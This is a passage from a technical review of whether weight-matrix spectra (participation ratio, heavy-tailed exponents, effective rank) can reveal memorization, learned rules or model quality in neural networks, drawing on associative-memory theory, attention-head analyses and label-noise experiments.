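Memorization, on the other hand, can take very few directions. A network can memorize its training set using a single vector a, chosen so that no two training examples have the same dot product with it. Each hidden unit computes a·x − b, with its own threshold b, and replaces negative results with zero. The next layer can combine N of these units into a piecewise linear function of a·x that fits any labels for N training examples. Every row of the first weight matrix equals a, so the matrix has rank 1 whatever the labels are.

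That network needs as many units as examples, but narrower networks also work. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020) proves that about 4N/d units of this type can fit N arbitrary labels when the inputs have d dimensions and lie in general position. For 60,000 examples with 784 dimensions, 308 units are enough, so the rank need not reach 512. However, this solution has large weights, which weight decay would penalize heavily. For random points and random binary labels, the paper calculates a total weight more than N times the smallest possible.

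Low-rank solutions exist for both rules and memorization, so rank counting depends on which solutions training prefers. Some theory supports the claim that learned rules have low rank. According to *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023), the middle layers of very deep networks have k dominant singular values, all close to 1, where k is the dimension of the representation that passes through them. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) describes this k as the smallest rank that can represent the training data. But the construction above passes any finite training set through a single direction. Memorization would then have a high rank only if training also favoured smooth functions. *Bottleneck Structure* studies this trade-off between low dimension and regularity.

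The prediction also depends on the layer. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analyzed the last layer of a classifier under the assumption that the earlier layers can produce any features. With weight decay and the usual classification loss, the class vectors at every global minimum have equal length and point as far apart as possible. For k classes, the last layer's weight matrix then has k − 1 equal singular values and one zero. If the classes are of equal size, reassigning the labels at random leaves this solution unchanged, because the features are free to follow the labels. The last layer of a ten-class network would therefore have a participation ratio of 9 whether the network had learned a rule or memorized random labels.

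*Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024) derives that, in a network without nonlinearities, the gradient at every layer has a rank no higher than the number of outputs, which is ten for ten classes. The bound holds for any labels, so the low rank of a single update doesn't show whether the labels were random. Successive updates can add up to a higher rank.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that must learn a rule from some examples and store random labels, the "facts", for the others. In its random-features version, the first weight matrix is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the readout vector. The first matrix therefore carries no information about the task and has a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum for any mixture of rule and facts.

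### The spectrum of a lookup table

A lookup table can be analyzed exactly. Take N random keys kᵢ and N random values vᵢ, each with d independent entries of variance 1/d. Each vector then has a length close to 1, and the dot product of two different ones is typically about 1/√d. Store all the pairs by adding them up:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ.

Each of the d² entries of W is a sum of N products with variance 1/d², so the squared entries, and therefore the eigenvalues, add up to about N. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the trace of WWᵀWWᵀ, which expands into terms of the form

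(kᵢ·kⱼ)(vⱼ·v_l)(k_l·k_m)(v_m·vᵢ).

Most of these average to zero. The N terms in which all four indices agree are each about 1. When i = j and l = m, the term reduces to about (vᵢ·v_l)², which averages 1/d, and there are about N² such terms. The same number of terms have j = l and m = i, and they reduce to about (kᵢ·kⱼ)². The sum is N + 2N²/d, so the participation ratio is

N² / (N + 2N²/d) = d / (2 + d/N).

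With few pairs, the participation ratio is close to N, as expected from rank counting. In 1,000 dimensions, 100 pairs give a ratio of 83. The ratio levels off as the table stores more pairs, reaching 333 with 1,000 pairs and 476 with 10,000. A 1,000 × 1,000 noise matrix has a ratio of 500.

The table with 10,000 pairs still works. Looking up kᵢ means multiplying it by W and comparing the result with every stored value. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, show that the correct value scores about 1, with fluctuations of √N/d, or 0.1. The wrong values score about 0 with the same fluctuations, and the highest reaches roughly √(2N ln N)/d, or 0.43. They prove that, for large d, W retrieves every pair with high probability if d²/(N ln N) is above 8, and here it is 10.9. A matrix that holds 10,000 retrievable pairs can therefore have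 a participation ratio within 5% of the value for noise.

A sensitive test could detect that difference. The participation ratio of a noise matrix this large varies by only about 1 from one draw to the next, so 476 would be clearly abnormal. But a noise matrix whose rows differ in variance by about 32% also has a participation ratio of 476. So a ratio of 476 might show that a matrix is not pure noise without showing that it stores anything.

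*How Does Attention Help?* (Seddik, 2026) derives the eigenvalue distribution of covariance matrices that combine two independent sources of randomness. The result also applies to this table, where the sources are the keys and the values. With 10,000 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is about 4.37 times the average, compared with 4 for noise. About nine of the 1,000 eigenvalues lie beyond the noise edge, so an analyst using the Marchenko-Pastur law would report about nine outliers, none of which would correspond to a fact.

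The table is also an example of distributed computation, because it stores ten times as many facts as there are directions. The correct scores vᵢᵀWkᵢ add up to the sum of the eigenvalues, and each singular direction contributes its eigenvalue to that total. Removing a direction therefore lowers the average correct score by that direction's share of the total. The largest direction's share is 0.44%, so removing it would slightly weaken the average fact without erasing any particular one. In this case the spectrum has a functional meaning, because it measures how much each direction contributes to retrieval as a whole.

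### Memories at full capacity

Adding up the pairs is a simple way to build a table, but a trained network could find a better one. Barnfield and colleagues proved that the best possible matrix works down to d²/(N ln N) = 2, and that no matrix works below that. In 1,000 dimensions, the limit is about 13,000 pairs for the plain sum and 46,000 for the best matrix.

The gap exists because, between 2 and 8, the plain sum answers a typical query correctly but a few keys suffer unusually strong interference. In their proof, Barnfield's group reserve a small block of coordinates to store corrections for those keys only. To show that no matrix can go below 2, they write retrieval as a list of inequalities, one for each correct value and each competitor. They then find positive weights for which the weighted inequalities add up to the contradiction 0 > 0. If N grows in proportion to d², perfect retrieval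 is impossible, but a matrix can still keep each correct value near the top of the ranking.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* also predicts the spectrum of the best matrix. At capacity, the singular values of an unrestricted square matrix have the same distribution as those of Gaussian noise. The spectrum therefore cannot distinguish a matrix that stores as many facts as its size allows from an untrained one, so a random-looking spectrum does not imply that a matrix contains no information.

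The spectrum does differ from the initial one when W is the product of two trained factors with a narrow layer between them. The best matrix of rank m has the spectrum of a d × d noise matrix with only the m largest singular values kept. If m is a quarter of d, the largest singular value is 1.6 times the smallest nonzero one. In a product of two random factors of that shape, which is the natural starting point, the ratio is 4.8. The participation ratio rises from 67% to 94% of the rank as the memory fills. In the paper's simulations, such products trained by gradient descent closely matched the predicted spectra.

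Learning therefore makes this spectrum flatter, which is the opposite of what we would expect if learned mechanisms always concentrated the spectrum. The query-key products in GPT-2 have flat spectra, which is compatible with a densely packed memory but is not evidence of one.

Capacity falls more slowly than rank. Measured by N ln N, it is proportional to the share of the sum of squared singular values that is kept. Keeping a quarter of the directions retains 62% of the capacity, and keeping half retains 89%.

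The best matrix differs from the plain sum in how its scores are distributed. In the plain sum, correct scores fluctuate as widely as wrong ones, so some fall too low. The best matrix raises each correct score to just above the level that the strongest competitor is likely to reach. Detecting this difference requires the keys and values as well as the matrix. The results also assume random, independent embeddings, whereas related words in a language model tend to have similar vectors.

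### A theory that predicts spectrum and error together

The lookup tables above contain no rule to learn. Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, analyzed data generated by a rule that an attention head has to recover from noisy examples. The rule is a hidden matrix S₀ that determines how strongly each pair of tokens should attend to each other. The head uses the same matrix W for queries and keys, so its query-key product is WWᵀ. It is trained with weight decay on random Gaussian tokens.

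For large dimensions, the theory gives the spectrum of the trained query-key product in four steps:

1. Start with the hidden matrix S₀.
2. Add a symmetric random matrix of strength δ, which represents the noise from having a limited number of examples.
3. Subtract ε from every eigenvalue and set negative results to zero. This is the effect of weight decay.
4. Multiply everything by a constant η.

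The same theory supplies the test error, and δ, ε and η enter both predictions. Simulations with 100 and 200 dimensions agreed with it.

For example, suppose S₀ has one direction of strength 3, δ is 1 and ε is 1.5. The random matrix alone has eigenvalues between −2 and 2. Adding it to S₀ moves the learned eigenvalue from 3 to 3 + 1/3 = 3.33. After the subtraction, about 93% of the eigenvalues are zero, 7% form a bulk between 0 and 0.5, and one outlier is at 1.83. If ε were 2, the bulk would vanish and only the outlier would remain. So a low-rank query-key product can come from weight decay acting on noise as well as from a low-rank rule.

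Weight decay helps here because it acts on W rather than directly on the product. Boncoraglio and colleagues compared the head with one that learns the whole query-key matrix directly, with a penalty on the matrix's squared entries. When S₀ has a low rank p₀, the factored version needs on the order of d·p₀ examples, and the direct version needs on the order of d².

If the strengths of the directions in S₀ fall off quickly and the head has learned the task well, the outliers correspond one to one with parts of the rule. The bulk comes from noise. The theory then splits most of the avoidable error into three parts: spurious directions in the bulk, parts of the rule still hidden there, and inaccuracies in the outliers. This result is the strongest theoretical case for reading learned features from a spectrum.

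The attention theory also seems to contradict the rank-counting argument. In the rank-counting argument, memorization creates hundreds of outliers, but in the attention theory, the head stores noise from its examples in the bulk. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of an outlier. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* takes the noise edge from the untrained matrix, so if training broadens the entire bulk, much of it counts as outliers. The attention theory defines the bulk by the noise as it is after training. The same trained matrix could therefore have hundreds of outliers by the first definition and none by the second.

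The spectrum also depends on the shape of the rule. If S₀ has a rank proportional to d, the learned part forms a second bulk instead of isolated outliers. If the strengths of S₀'s directions follow a power law, the head learns the directions in order from strongest to weakest, and in some regimes the spectrum develops a heavy tail that reflects the structure of the task.

The theory applies to a single head on artificial data, and the head has exactly the form needed to represent the rule. It does not cover the same head on tasks without such a rule. The interpretation of the outliers also relies on an extension of the main result that the paper supports with simulations but does not prove.

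### Facts stored as geometry

Both theories so far keep arbitrary facts apart from structure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) found that networks may not keep them apart. The researchers trained transformers and other sequence models to memorize the edges of a graph of many paths that share only their starting node. No edge follows from the others, so the network has to memorize every one. They then gave the network the last node of a path and asked for the first node after the start.

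On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, networks trained on three quarters of the paths reached up to 100% accuracy on the rest. They had placed the nodes of each path close together in the embedding space, so they could answer by finding a nearby point. With a lookup table, they would have had to chain six to ten lookups backwards along the path. Such a chain should be extremely hard to learn, because training gave no feedback on the intermediate steps.

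The researchers call this geometric memory. In a lookup table, the score for a pair of nodes u and v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where the embeddings Φ are arbitrary vectors and W stores the facts. A geometric memory stores the facts in the positions of the embeddings instead, and the score is Φ(u)·Φ(v).

The same facts can produce very different spectra, depending on how the nodes are embedded. A lookup table for a ring of 100 nodes, each linked to its two neighbours, has a participation ratio of 67 if it is built on perpendicular embeddings. A two-layer network in the experiments learned a two-dimensional embedding of a ring, although it had room for 100 dimensions. If the 100 nodes lie evenly on a circle, the matrix of their dot products has two equal nonzero singular values and a participation ratio of 2. The first spectrum would suggest widespread storage and the second a compact rule.

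Noroozizadeh and colleagues ruled out several obvious explanations for the geometry. It appeared even when they trained only on single edges, so the path-finding task did not cause it. The networks had room for a lookup table and formed one when the researchers froze the embeddings. In small graphs, gradient descent reached the lookup table within two steps, while the geometry took about 100. The geometry was also not much more compact, because the lookup table needs at most twice as many bits for sparse graphs such as these. Researchers still don't know why training moves on from a solution that already works.

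A concentrated spectrum is therefore compatible with pure memorization of the training data. But the geometry also encodes which nodes lie on the same path, and that information carries over to questions that were not in the training data. Such a network has both memorized facts and learned structure, because it stores the facts by building the structure.

The experiments are limited to artificial graphs, and the concentration was weaker in deeper networks than in the two-layer one. The researchers suspect that transformers mix both kinds of memory. They think the lookup picture is sufficient for disjoint facts, and that geometry is needed only when facts depend on each other, as links in a graph do. In their simple models, the geometry was in the token embeddings, so someone who examined only the matrices between the embeddings would have missed it.

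### The same spectrum with a different function

Even a complete theory of spectra could not fully determine what a matrix computes, because a spectrum leaves out the singular vectors in U and V. Replacing both with random rotations keeps every singular value but sends inputs in unrelated directions. For example, the identity matrix and a random rotation both have singular values that all equal 1, but the identity copies its input while the rotation mixes its input's coordinates.

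After the replacement, W has no relation to the keys and values in the table of 10,000 pairs, so each lookup is a guess among 10,000 candidates. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* notes that a matrix chosen independently of the pairs satisfies any given one with probability 1/N, so on average one of the 10,000 answers would be right.

Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million free parameters. Its spectrum accounts for 1,000 of them, and U and V account for the other 999,000. U and V determine which inputs the matrix responds to and what it outputs for each, which is what "rule" and "lookup table" describe.

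A spectrum alone therefore cannot identify a mechanism. It could still be informative if we know how the network was trained, because training does not choose U and V at random. Among networks with the same architecture, data and weight decay, those that memorize might reliably have different spectra from those that generalize. The algebra does not determine whether they do.

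## Heavy-tailed spectra as a measure of model quality

Most measurements of trained spectra are used to study how well a model performs on new data, a broader question than memorization. Much of this work tests heavy-tailed self-regularization, a theory by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney. They argue that in good models the density of large eigenvalues falls off slowly, in proportion to λ^(−α), and that a smaller tail exponent α goes with better generalization. Computing α requires only the weights, so if the claim holds, someone could tell good models from bad ones without any training or test data.

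### From a random bulk to a heavy tail

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined image classifiers that other groups had trained and found that nearly all the large modern ones deviate strongly from the Marchenko-Pastur law. *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) compares a layer that mostly fits the law with one that does not. The first is a 2,450-by-500 layer of LeNet5, a 1998 network for reading digits, which they retrained. Most of its 500 eigenvalues fit the law, with an edge near 3.5, but a few extend past the edge to about 5, and several clear outliers reach up to 25. The second is a 4,096-by-1,000 layer of AlexNet, from 2012. Its spectrum has no visible edge, and no Marchenko-Pastur curve they tried fits the bulk.

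They explain the difference by treating W as noise plus signal. A weak signal adds outliers to a random bulk. They model a W with strong correlations throughout as a matrix whose entries are independent draws from a distribution with density falling off as 1/x^(1+μ). For μ below 4, the eigenvalues of such a matrix have a power-law tail with α = 1 + μ/2. For μ above 4, the spectrum tends to the Marchenko-Pastur law, which matches the fourth-power condition that Ding and Yang proved for the edge. The heavy-tailed matrix is only a model of W, whose actual entries need not be heavy-tailed and are certainly not independent.

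The theory sorts spectra into "5+1 phases", in order of increasing structure:

- Random-like: the spectrum follows the Marchenko-Pastur law.
- Bleeding-out: some eigenvalues spill just past the edge.
- Bulk+spikes: clear outliers stand apart from an intact bulk.
- Bulk-decay: the bulk starts to lose its Marchenko-Pastur shape.
- Heavy-tailed: no edge separates bulk from outliers, and a power law fits the tail.
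- Rank collapse, the "+1": one or a few huge eigenvalues dominate, and the rest of the matrix loses nearly all its rank.

Martin and Mahoney tested this with a small version of AlexNet, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. As they reduced the batch size, the number of examples used for each update, from 500 to 2, the spectra of the fully connected layers changed continuously from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. Rank collapse occurred only when they added an extreme penalty on the size of the weights.

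The experiment deliberately varied one setting, the batch size, which makes it stronger evidence than a survey of finished models. But batch size could affect the spectrum and the accuracy separately. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and they also mean more updates for the same number of passes through the data: 250 times as many with a batch size of 2 as with a batch size of 500.

### How the fit affects the exponent

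The standard tool for this analysis is WeightWatcher, an open-source program that dates from 2018. In outline, fitting one matrix takes five steps:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW.
2. Choose a cutoff λ_min and keep the k eigenvalues above it.
3. Estimate α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min), where the sum runs over those k eigenvalues.
4. Measure the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve.
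5. Repeat with other cutoffs and keep the one with the smallest distance.

The formula in step 3 is the maximum-likelihood estimate for a power law with no upper limit. Some authors report the exponent of the cumulative distribution instead, which is smaller by one.

Step 3 returns a number whether or not the data follow a power law. Applied to the Marchenko-Pastur curve, it gives these exponents for large matrices of pure noise:

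| Noise matrix | Tail = largest half of the eigenvalues | Tail = largest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| Proportions of 512 by 100 | 3.8 | 11.7 |

Martin and Mahoney associate power-law exponents near 2 with the best models and exponents well above 6 with poorly trained ones. However, a square matrix of random noise can yield an exponent in either range, depending on the cutoff used to fit the tail.

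The distance in step 4 gives some protection against mistaking noise for a power law. For the square matrix with the lower cutoff, the fitted curve places 13% of the tail beyond the largest eigenvalue that noise can produce, and this misfit would be obvious in a matrix with thousands of eigenvalues. But a 512-by-100 layer has only 50 eigenvalues in its upper half, and the corresponding gap of 11% is within the ordinary sampling error for 50 independent values, so a standard test would accept the power law. Having few eigenvalues in the tail also makes α imprecise. Its standard error is about (α − 1)/√k, or 0.28 for an exponent of 3 fitted to 50 eigenvalues.

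Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, advise against relying on the power law when a spectrum has no straight section on logarithmic axes, which in practice usually means a fitted α above 4. They also fit a power law with an exponential cutoff, x^(−β)exp(−λx), starting at the peak of the histogram. Fixing the starting point was faster and more stable, and it removed a bias, because a search over starting points can reduce the distance simply by fitting less of the data. Hu and colleagues use the Hill estimator, which is the formula in step 3 with k set by the analyst. They report that it has been more reliable than the full search for tuning training with α.

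Most image classifiers contain convolutional layers, whose weights form a four-dimensional array. An analyst can split a layer with 3-by-3 filters into nine matrices or combine the weights into one, and this choice changes the number of eigenvalues and the shape of the matrix.

### Evidence from published image classifiers

Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, surveyed over 50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and took their accuracies from public reports. They measured each model with α̂, a weighted version of α calculated by multiplying each matrix's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and combining the results over the whole network. A lower α̂ should mean a better model.

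In the VGG series, α̂ fell from 1.84 to 0.81 as accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.3% over eight models, with one small reversal. The fifteen ResNets followed the same trend, with several outliers. In the survey, eight of eleven further series count as successes and three as counterexamples. In two of the counterexamples, ResNeXt and FDMobileNet, the more accurate models had higher α̂, and the third showed no pattern.

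The count of eight overstates the evidence. Four of those series contain only two models, so chance alone would get each one right half the time. One of the four, SqueezeNet, is a failure according to the survey's table, because the more accurate model scored 2.55 and the other 1.56. Their accuracies differed by only half a percentage point, though.

The pattern also held only within a series. A 12-layer ResNet with 63.8% accuracy scored 0.74, slightly better than the best VGG model, whose accuracy was more than ten points higher.

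*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2021, *Nature Communications*) compared α̂ with ordinary measures of weight size. The table gives the share of the variation in accuracy that each measure explains (R²) within four series.

| Series | Models | Sum of eigenvalues (log) | Largest eigenvalue (log) | α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
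| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These correlations are high, but the largest eigenvalue alone did better than α̂ in two of the four series. The advantage of α̂ is clearest in ResNet-1K, the series with the most models.

Model size is the main confounder. Within a series, the training data and general design stay fixed, while depth, and sometimes width, varies. All the measures ranked the five ResNets perfectly by accuracy, but counting layers would give the same ranking. To show that a spectrum adds information beyond size, a study would have to compare models of equal size. The VGG series allows a small test, because the survey included each of its four depths with and without batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training. At every depth, the version with batch normalization was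 more accurate and had a lower α̂. However, batch normalization also makes a network insensitive to the overall scale of many of its weights, and α̂ depends on that scale.

That dependence can reverse the meaning of the score. If a matrix's largest eigenvalue is 0.1, its logarithm to base 10 is −1, so an α of 2 contributes −2 to the score and an α of 4 contributes −4. The larger α, which indicates a lighter tail, then gets the better score, contrary to the theory. Five of the fifteen ResNets in the 2019 survey had a negative α̂, which is possible only if some of their matrices had largest eigenvalues below 1.

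The 2021 study also summarizes 108 of more than 400 models, drawn from 17 architectures. This summary adds little support because it leaves out every architecture in which the measures did not correlate positively with test error, and it reports average R² values near 3.9, although R² cannot exceed 1.

Accuracy can also be predicted from weights without measuring heavy tails. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used simple statistics of the weights to predict the accuracy of small convolutional networks, with an R² above 0.98. The networks came from a collection of 120,000 trained on four datasets. Martin and colleagues caution that results from such small models may not extend to large ones.

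### Evidence from language models

The 2021 study also compared OpenAI's GPT with GPT2-small, which has the same number of layers but was trained on a larger and better dataset. The weaker GPT looked better by α̂, with 7.01 against 9.62, because some of its matrices had unusually small largest eigenvalues. The plain average of α gave the right order. α reached 12 in some layers of GPT but stayed at or below about 6 in GPT2-small. The researchers therefore recommend α̂ for comparing well-trained models and the plain average for finding badly trained ones. This is reasonable advice, but users must already know roughly how good the models are to choose the right score. The average α barely changed among the larger GPT-2 models, at 3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for the largest.

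Some of the matrices in this analysis have 2,304 rows and 768 columns because they stack the query, key and value matrices of all heads. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K changes the spectrum of such a stack, and can change its α, even though the model still computes the same function.

In a more controlled test, Yang's group trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the number of training sentences (from 160,000 to 2.56 million), the learning rate, and either the width or the depth. They compared 28 measures with the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality.

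When the researchers tuned the learning rate and depth for each amount of data, the models with heavier tails translated better. The tuned models differed mainly in how much data they saw, so the result shows that the tail responds to the amount of training data. Among poorly tuned models, the relation could reverse. Adding models with very high learning rates produced a Simpson's paradox, in which the trend within each group was the opposite of the trend across all models. An auditor with a single unfamiliar model would not know which trend applied.

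Yang and colleagues also followed each model through training. The best measure by median rank correlation was the λ of an exponential fit, exp(−λx), which is not a heavy-tailed distribution. They class λ as a "shape" measure rather than a "scale" measure such as a norm, but it depends on scale too. Doubling every weight multiplies the eigenvalues by 4 and divides λ by 4, while leaving α unchanged. If the weights grow as a model improves, λ will fall and track quality even if the shape of the spectrum stays the same. Norms would then rise with quality, and the study did find that ranking models by norm gives the opposite order to the one norm-based theories predict. Growth in the weights could explain part of both results.

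More recent models fit the theory less well. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models with the OLMo 2 design on 20 to 400 billion tokens and also examined public models trained on trillions. A power-law tail had formed by 20 billion tokens. Further training improved the models, but their spectra fitted a power law less well. From 100 billion tokens onward, the spectra of the attention heads developed outliers and several narrow peaks that neither the Marchenko-Pastur law nor a power law describes. The MLP matrices stayed closer to the theory. Martin and Mahoney's speculation that all large, well-optimized networks would have heavy-tailed spectra now looks too simple for attention heads.

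Borodin's group calls a power-law tail "necessary but not sufficient" for better performance. Their data support the claim that it is not sufficient, but showing that it is necessary would require trying to train a good model without one.

### Contests and the choice of target

A 2020 contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference asked entrants to predict how well networks generalize. According to Yang and colleagues, the organizers wanted a measure that ranks models similarly to the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. Yang's group objects that the gap does not show which model is better. For example, a model with 1% error on training data and 6% on new data would have a larger gap (5 points) than a model with 10% and 12% (2 points), but half the error on new data.

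This problem matters most for language models, whose training error usually stays well above zero. In the translation experiments, norms and other scale measures predicted the gap well and BLEU poorly, while most shape measures did the reverse. A low rank among predictors of the gap is therefore not decisive evidence against α. The objection doesn't resolve the inconsistent trends, though, because Martin and Mahoney have reported the same kind of Simpson's paradox in another collection of models.

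### Matrix shape and the origins of heavy tails

The exponents for pure noise in the table above depend on the shape of the matrix. Hu and colleagues correct this bias by analyzing every matrix in blocks of the same proportions. Besides improving pruning, as reported earlier, their correction lowered the error of fine-tuned scientific models by up to 5.66%. It also helped when they used α to set each layer's learning rate in an image classifier. These gains show that the corrected α is more useful for adjusting pruning and training layer by layer, but they aren't a direct test of whether it predicts which of two models is better.

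The bias affects stable rank as well as α. Yang and colleagues found that stable rank was a poor measure of quality when they varied the width of their models, because wider matrices have a higher stable rank however good the model is.

Another objection is that heavy tails have several possible causes. Martin and colleagues mention two from physics. One is self-organized criticality, in which a system drifts by itself toward a state with correlations at every scale. The other is multiplicative noise in training. If random factors repeatedly multiply the weights, a few can become very large even when the noise carries no information about the task. Small batches make gradients noisier, so this noise could explain the results of the batch-size experiment even if the tail is unrelated to what the network learned. The data could also be a cause, since language in particular has many heavy-tailed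 distributions. In the attention theory of Boncoraglio and colleagues, a heavy tail can come directly from a task whose parts vary in strength according to a power law.

Martin and colleagues reply that their method doesn't require knowing what causes heavy tails, and that the cause may differ between models. That is a fair defence of α as an empirical score, but it also means that we can't identify the cause from a heavy tail alone.

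### An ideal exponent of 2

Martin and Hinrichs tried to give the score a theoretical basis in *SETOL* (2025). They call the theory semi-empirical, after methods in nuclear physics and quantum chemistry that derive an equation's form from theory and take some of its parameters from measurements. Their theory uses the measured spectrum of a trained layer to estimate how much that layer contributes to generalization.

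According to the theory, learning is ideal when α = 2, and smaller values indicate overfitting. The theory adds a second condition for ideal learning, based on the renormalization group, a technique from physics that replaces the weakly correlated parts of a system with their average effect. It also describes warning signs such as "correlation traps", which come up again with grokking.

A power law has a finite average only when α is above 2. In that case, each eigenvalue's share of the tail's total shrinks as the number of eigenvalues in the tail grows. For α = 3 and 400 eigenvalues in the tail, the largest is typically about 20 times the cutoff and makes up about 2.5% of the total. When α is below 2, the largest eigenvalue keeps a substantial share however many there are, about half at α = 1.5. An exponent below 2 therefore means that a few directions dominate the matrix, which resembles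 the approach to rank collapse.

However, a matrix dominated by a few directions is not necessarily overfitted. In Martin and Mahoney's own survey of nearly 10,000 matrices from public models, 70–80% had an α between 2 and 4, but 10–20% had an α below 2. Either many layers in successful models are overfitted, or the boundary at 2 is less sharp than the theory suggests.

Martin and Hinrichs tested the theory's assumptions on a three-layer network and reported excellent agreement. In that network and in large public models, α and the second condition also agreed closely. Both come from the same spectrum, so their agreement is not independent evidence that either measures quality.

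### Effective rank in 108 language models

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested a different spectral measure with much better control over training. They trained 108 models in the style of OLMo, an openly documented family, with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters and 8 to 128 billion training tokens, and varied the batch size, weight decay and learning rate. Their main measure, computed from singular values, was the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The main results therefore do not concern attention or MLP matrices.

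Earlier work on Pythia, another family of small language models, had linked a low effective rank in this matrix to poor performance. In the new models, a higher rank tended to go with a lower loss, but with many exceptions. The effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum among 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5. Loss on the original kind of text predicted loss on new kinds of text much better than the rank did. The rank also did not reliably predict how well a model learned Python code in later training, or how much it forgot in the process.

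A random baseline helps explain some of the exceptions. A random matrix for a vocabulary of 50,000 and vectors of 500 dimensions has an effective rank of about 99.9% of the maximum. Many of the poor models with a high rank trained on few tokens with large batches, so they received relatively few updates and may have kept more of their random initialization.

The study also found that a low rank is not enough to cause the decline in small Pythia models, which get worse near the end of training as their rank drops sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model that matched the smallest Pythia except in the arrangement of its attention layers, and it neither got worse nor lost rank. When they trained it on fewer tokens with a smaller batch size, its rank fell substantially, but its loss still did not rise.

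One practical use remained. In the smallest models, compressing the weights to fewer bits almost always did more damage when the rank was lower.

The effective rank depended strongly on training settings. Larger batches raised it, and lower weight decay reduced it, so weight decay does not always lower rank. The effect of batch size agrees with Martin and Mahoney's experiment, where smaller batches also produced more concentrated spectra. But in their image classifier, more concentrated spectra went with better accuracy, while the best of these language models usually had a high effective rank. Both results can be right because the studies measured different statistics in different matrices, but together they rule out a general rule that concentration is good or bad.

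Two other geometric measures of the unembedding matrix also did not reliably predict performance: the average similarity between token vectors and how evenly the vectors spread over directions. The vectors the model computes at its final layer barely changed with the training settings and did not explain the differences in performance. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend using such measures to diagnose training and comparing them only between models with matching settings.

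### A quality score does not identify a mechanism

Heavy-tailed self-regularization is a theory of how well a layer has captured correlations in its data. Martin and Mahoney do not claim that α shows whether a layer follows a rule, looks up answers or spreads its computation over many units. Even if α correlated perfectly with accuracy, it would not show which of these a layer does, because two equally accurate models can work differently.

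The score can also fail to detect any learning. The best possible associative memory, filled to capacity with facts, has the spectrum of Gaussian noise, so it would fall in the theory's random-like phase, the same phase as an untrained matrix.

Borodin and colleagues found a similar limit in real language models. They continued training general models on specialized material such as mathematics, and the singular values hardly changed. When they restored the old singular values and kept the new singular vectors, the models' quality did not change. The new skill therefore depended on the singular vectors, U and V. Since α is computed from the singular values alone, it would be nearly the same before and after a model learned to solve mathematics problems.

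They also tested whether spectra could identify the attention heads that mattered for the new skill. They restored heads to their earlier weights one after another, ordered by α or by the quality of the power-law fit, and measured accuracy on school mathematics problems. These orders worked about as well as random ones. Ordering heads by the measured effect of restoring each one separately worked much better, but measuring those effects requires running the model.

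## Networks made to memorize, compared with networks that generalize

Surveys of finished models are weak evidence about memorization because nobody knows how much each model memorized. Experimenters can avoid this problem by replacing some training labels with random ones. A random label follows no rule, so a network that reproduces it must have memorized that example. The larger the share of random labels, the more a network must memorize to fit the training labels, and researchers can check whether the spectrum changes with that share.

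### Label noise and test accuracy

Loftus, in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained MLPs on the MNIST digits, each with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and ten outputs. The share of random training labels ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points, with three networks at each of the 21 levels. Test labels were always correct. A separate experiment kept all the labels correct and instead varied width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, in 180 combinations.

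The table shows how well several measures predict test accuracy, scored by leave-one-out R². Computing this score means fitting a straight line to all the settings but one, predicting the accuracy of the setting left out, and repeating this for every setting. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

| Measure | 21 noise levels | 180 settings, clean labels |
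|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent of one inner layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of that layer, from squares | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Norm of all weights together | 0.044 | 0.219 |
| Largest singular value in any layer | below 0 | 0.103 |

The tail exponent predicted accuracy almost perfectly when the noise varied. On clean data it did slightly worse than the plain norm of the weights, and no measure did well. One reason is that the networks trained on clean data differed little in accuracy, from 91.1% to 98.6%. But Loftus also found that the measures predicted accuracy only weakly on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where it ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%.

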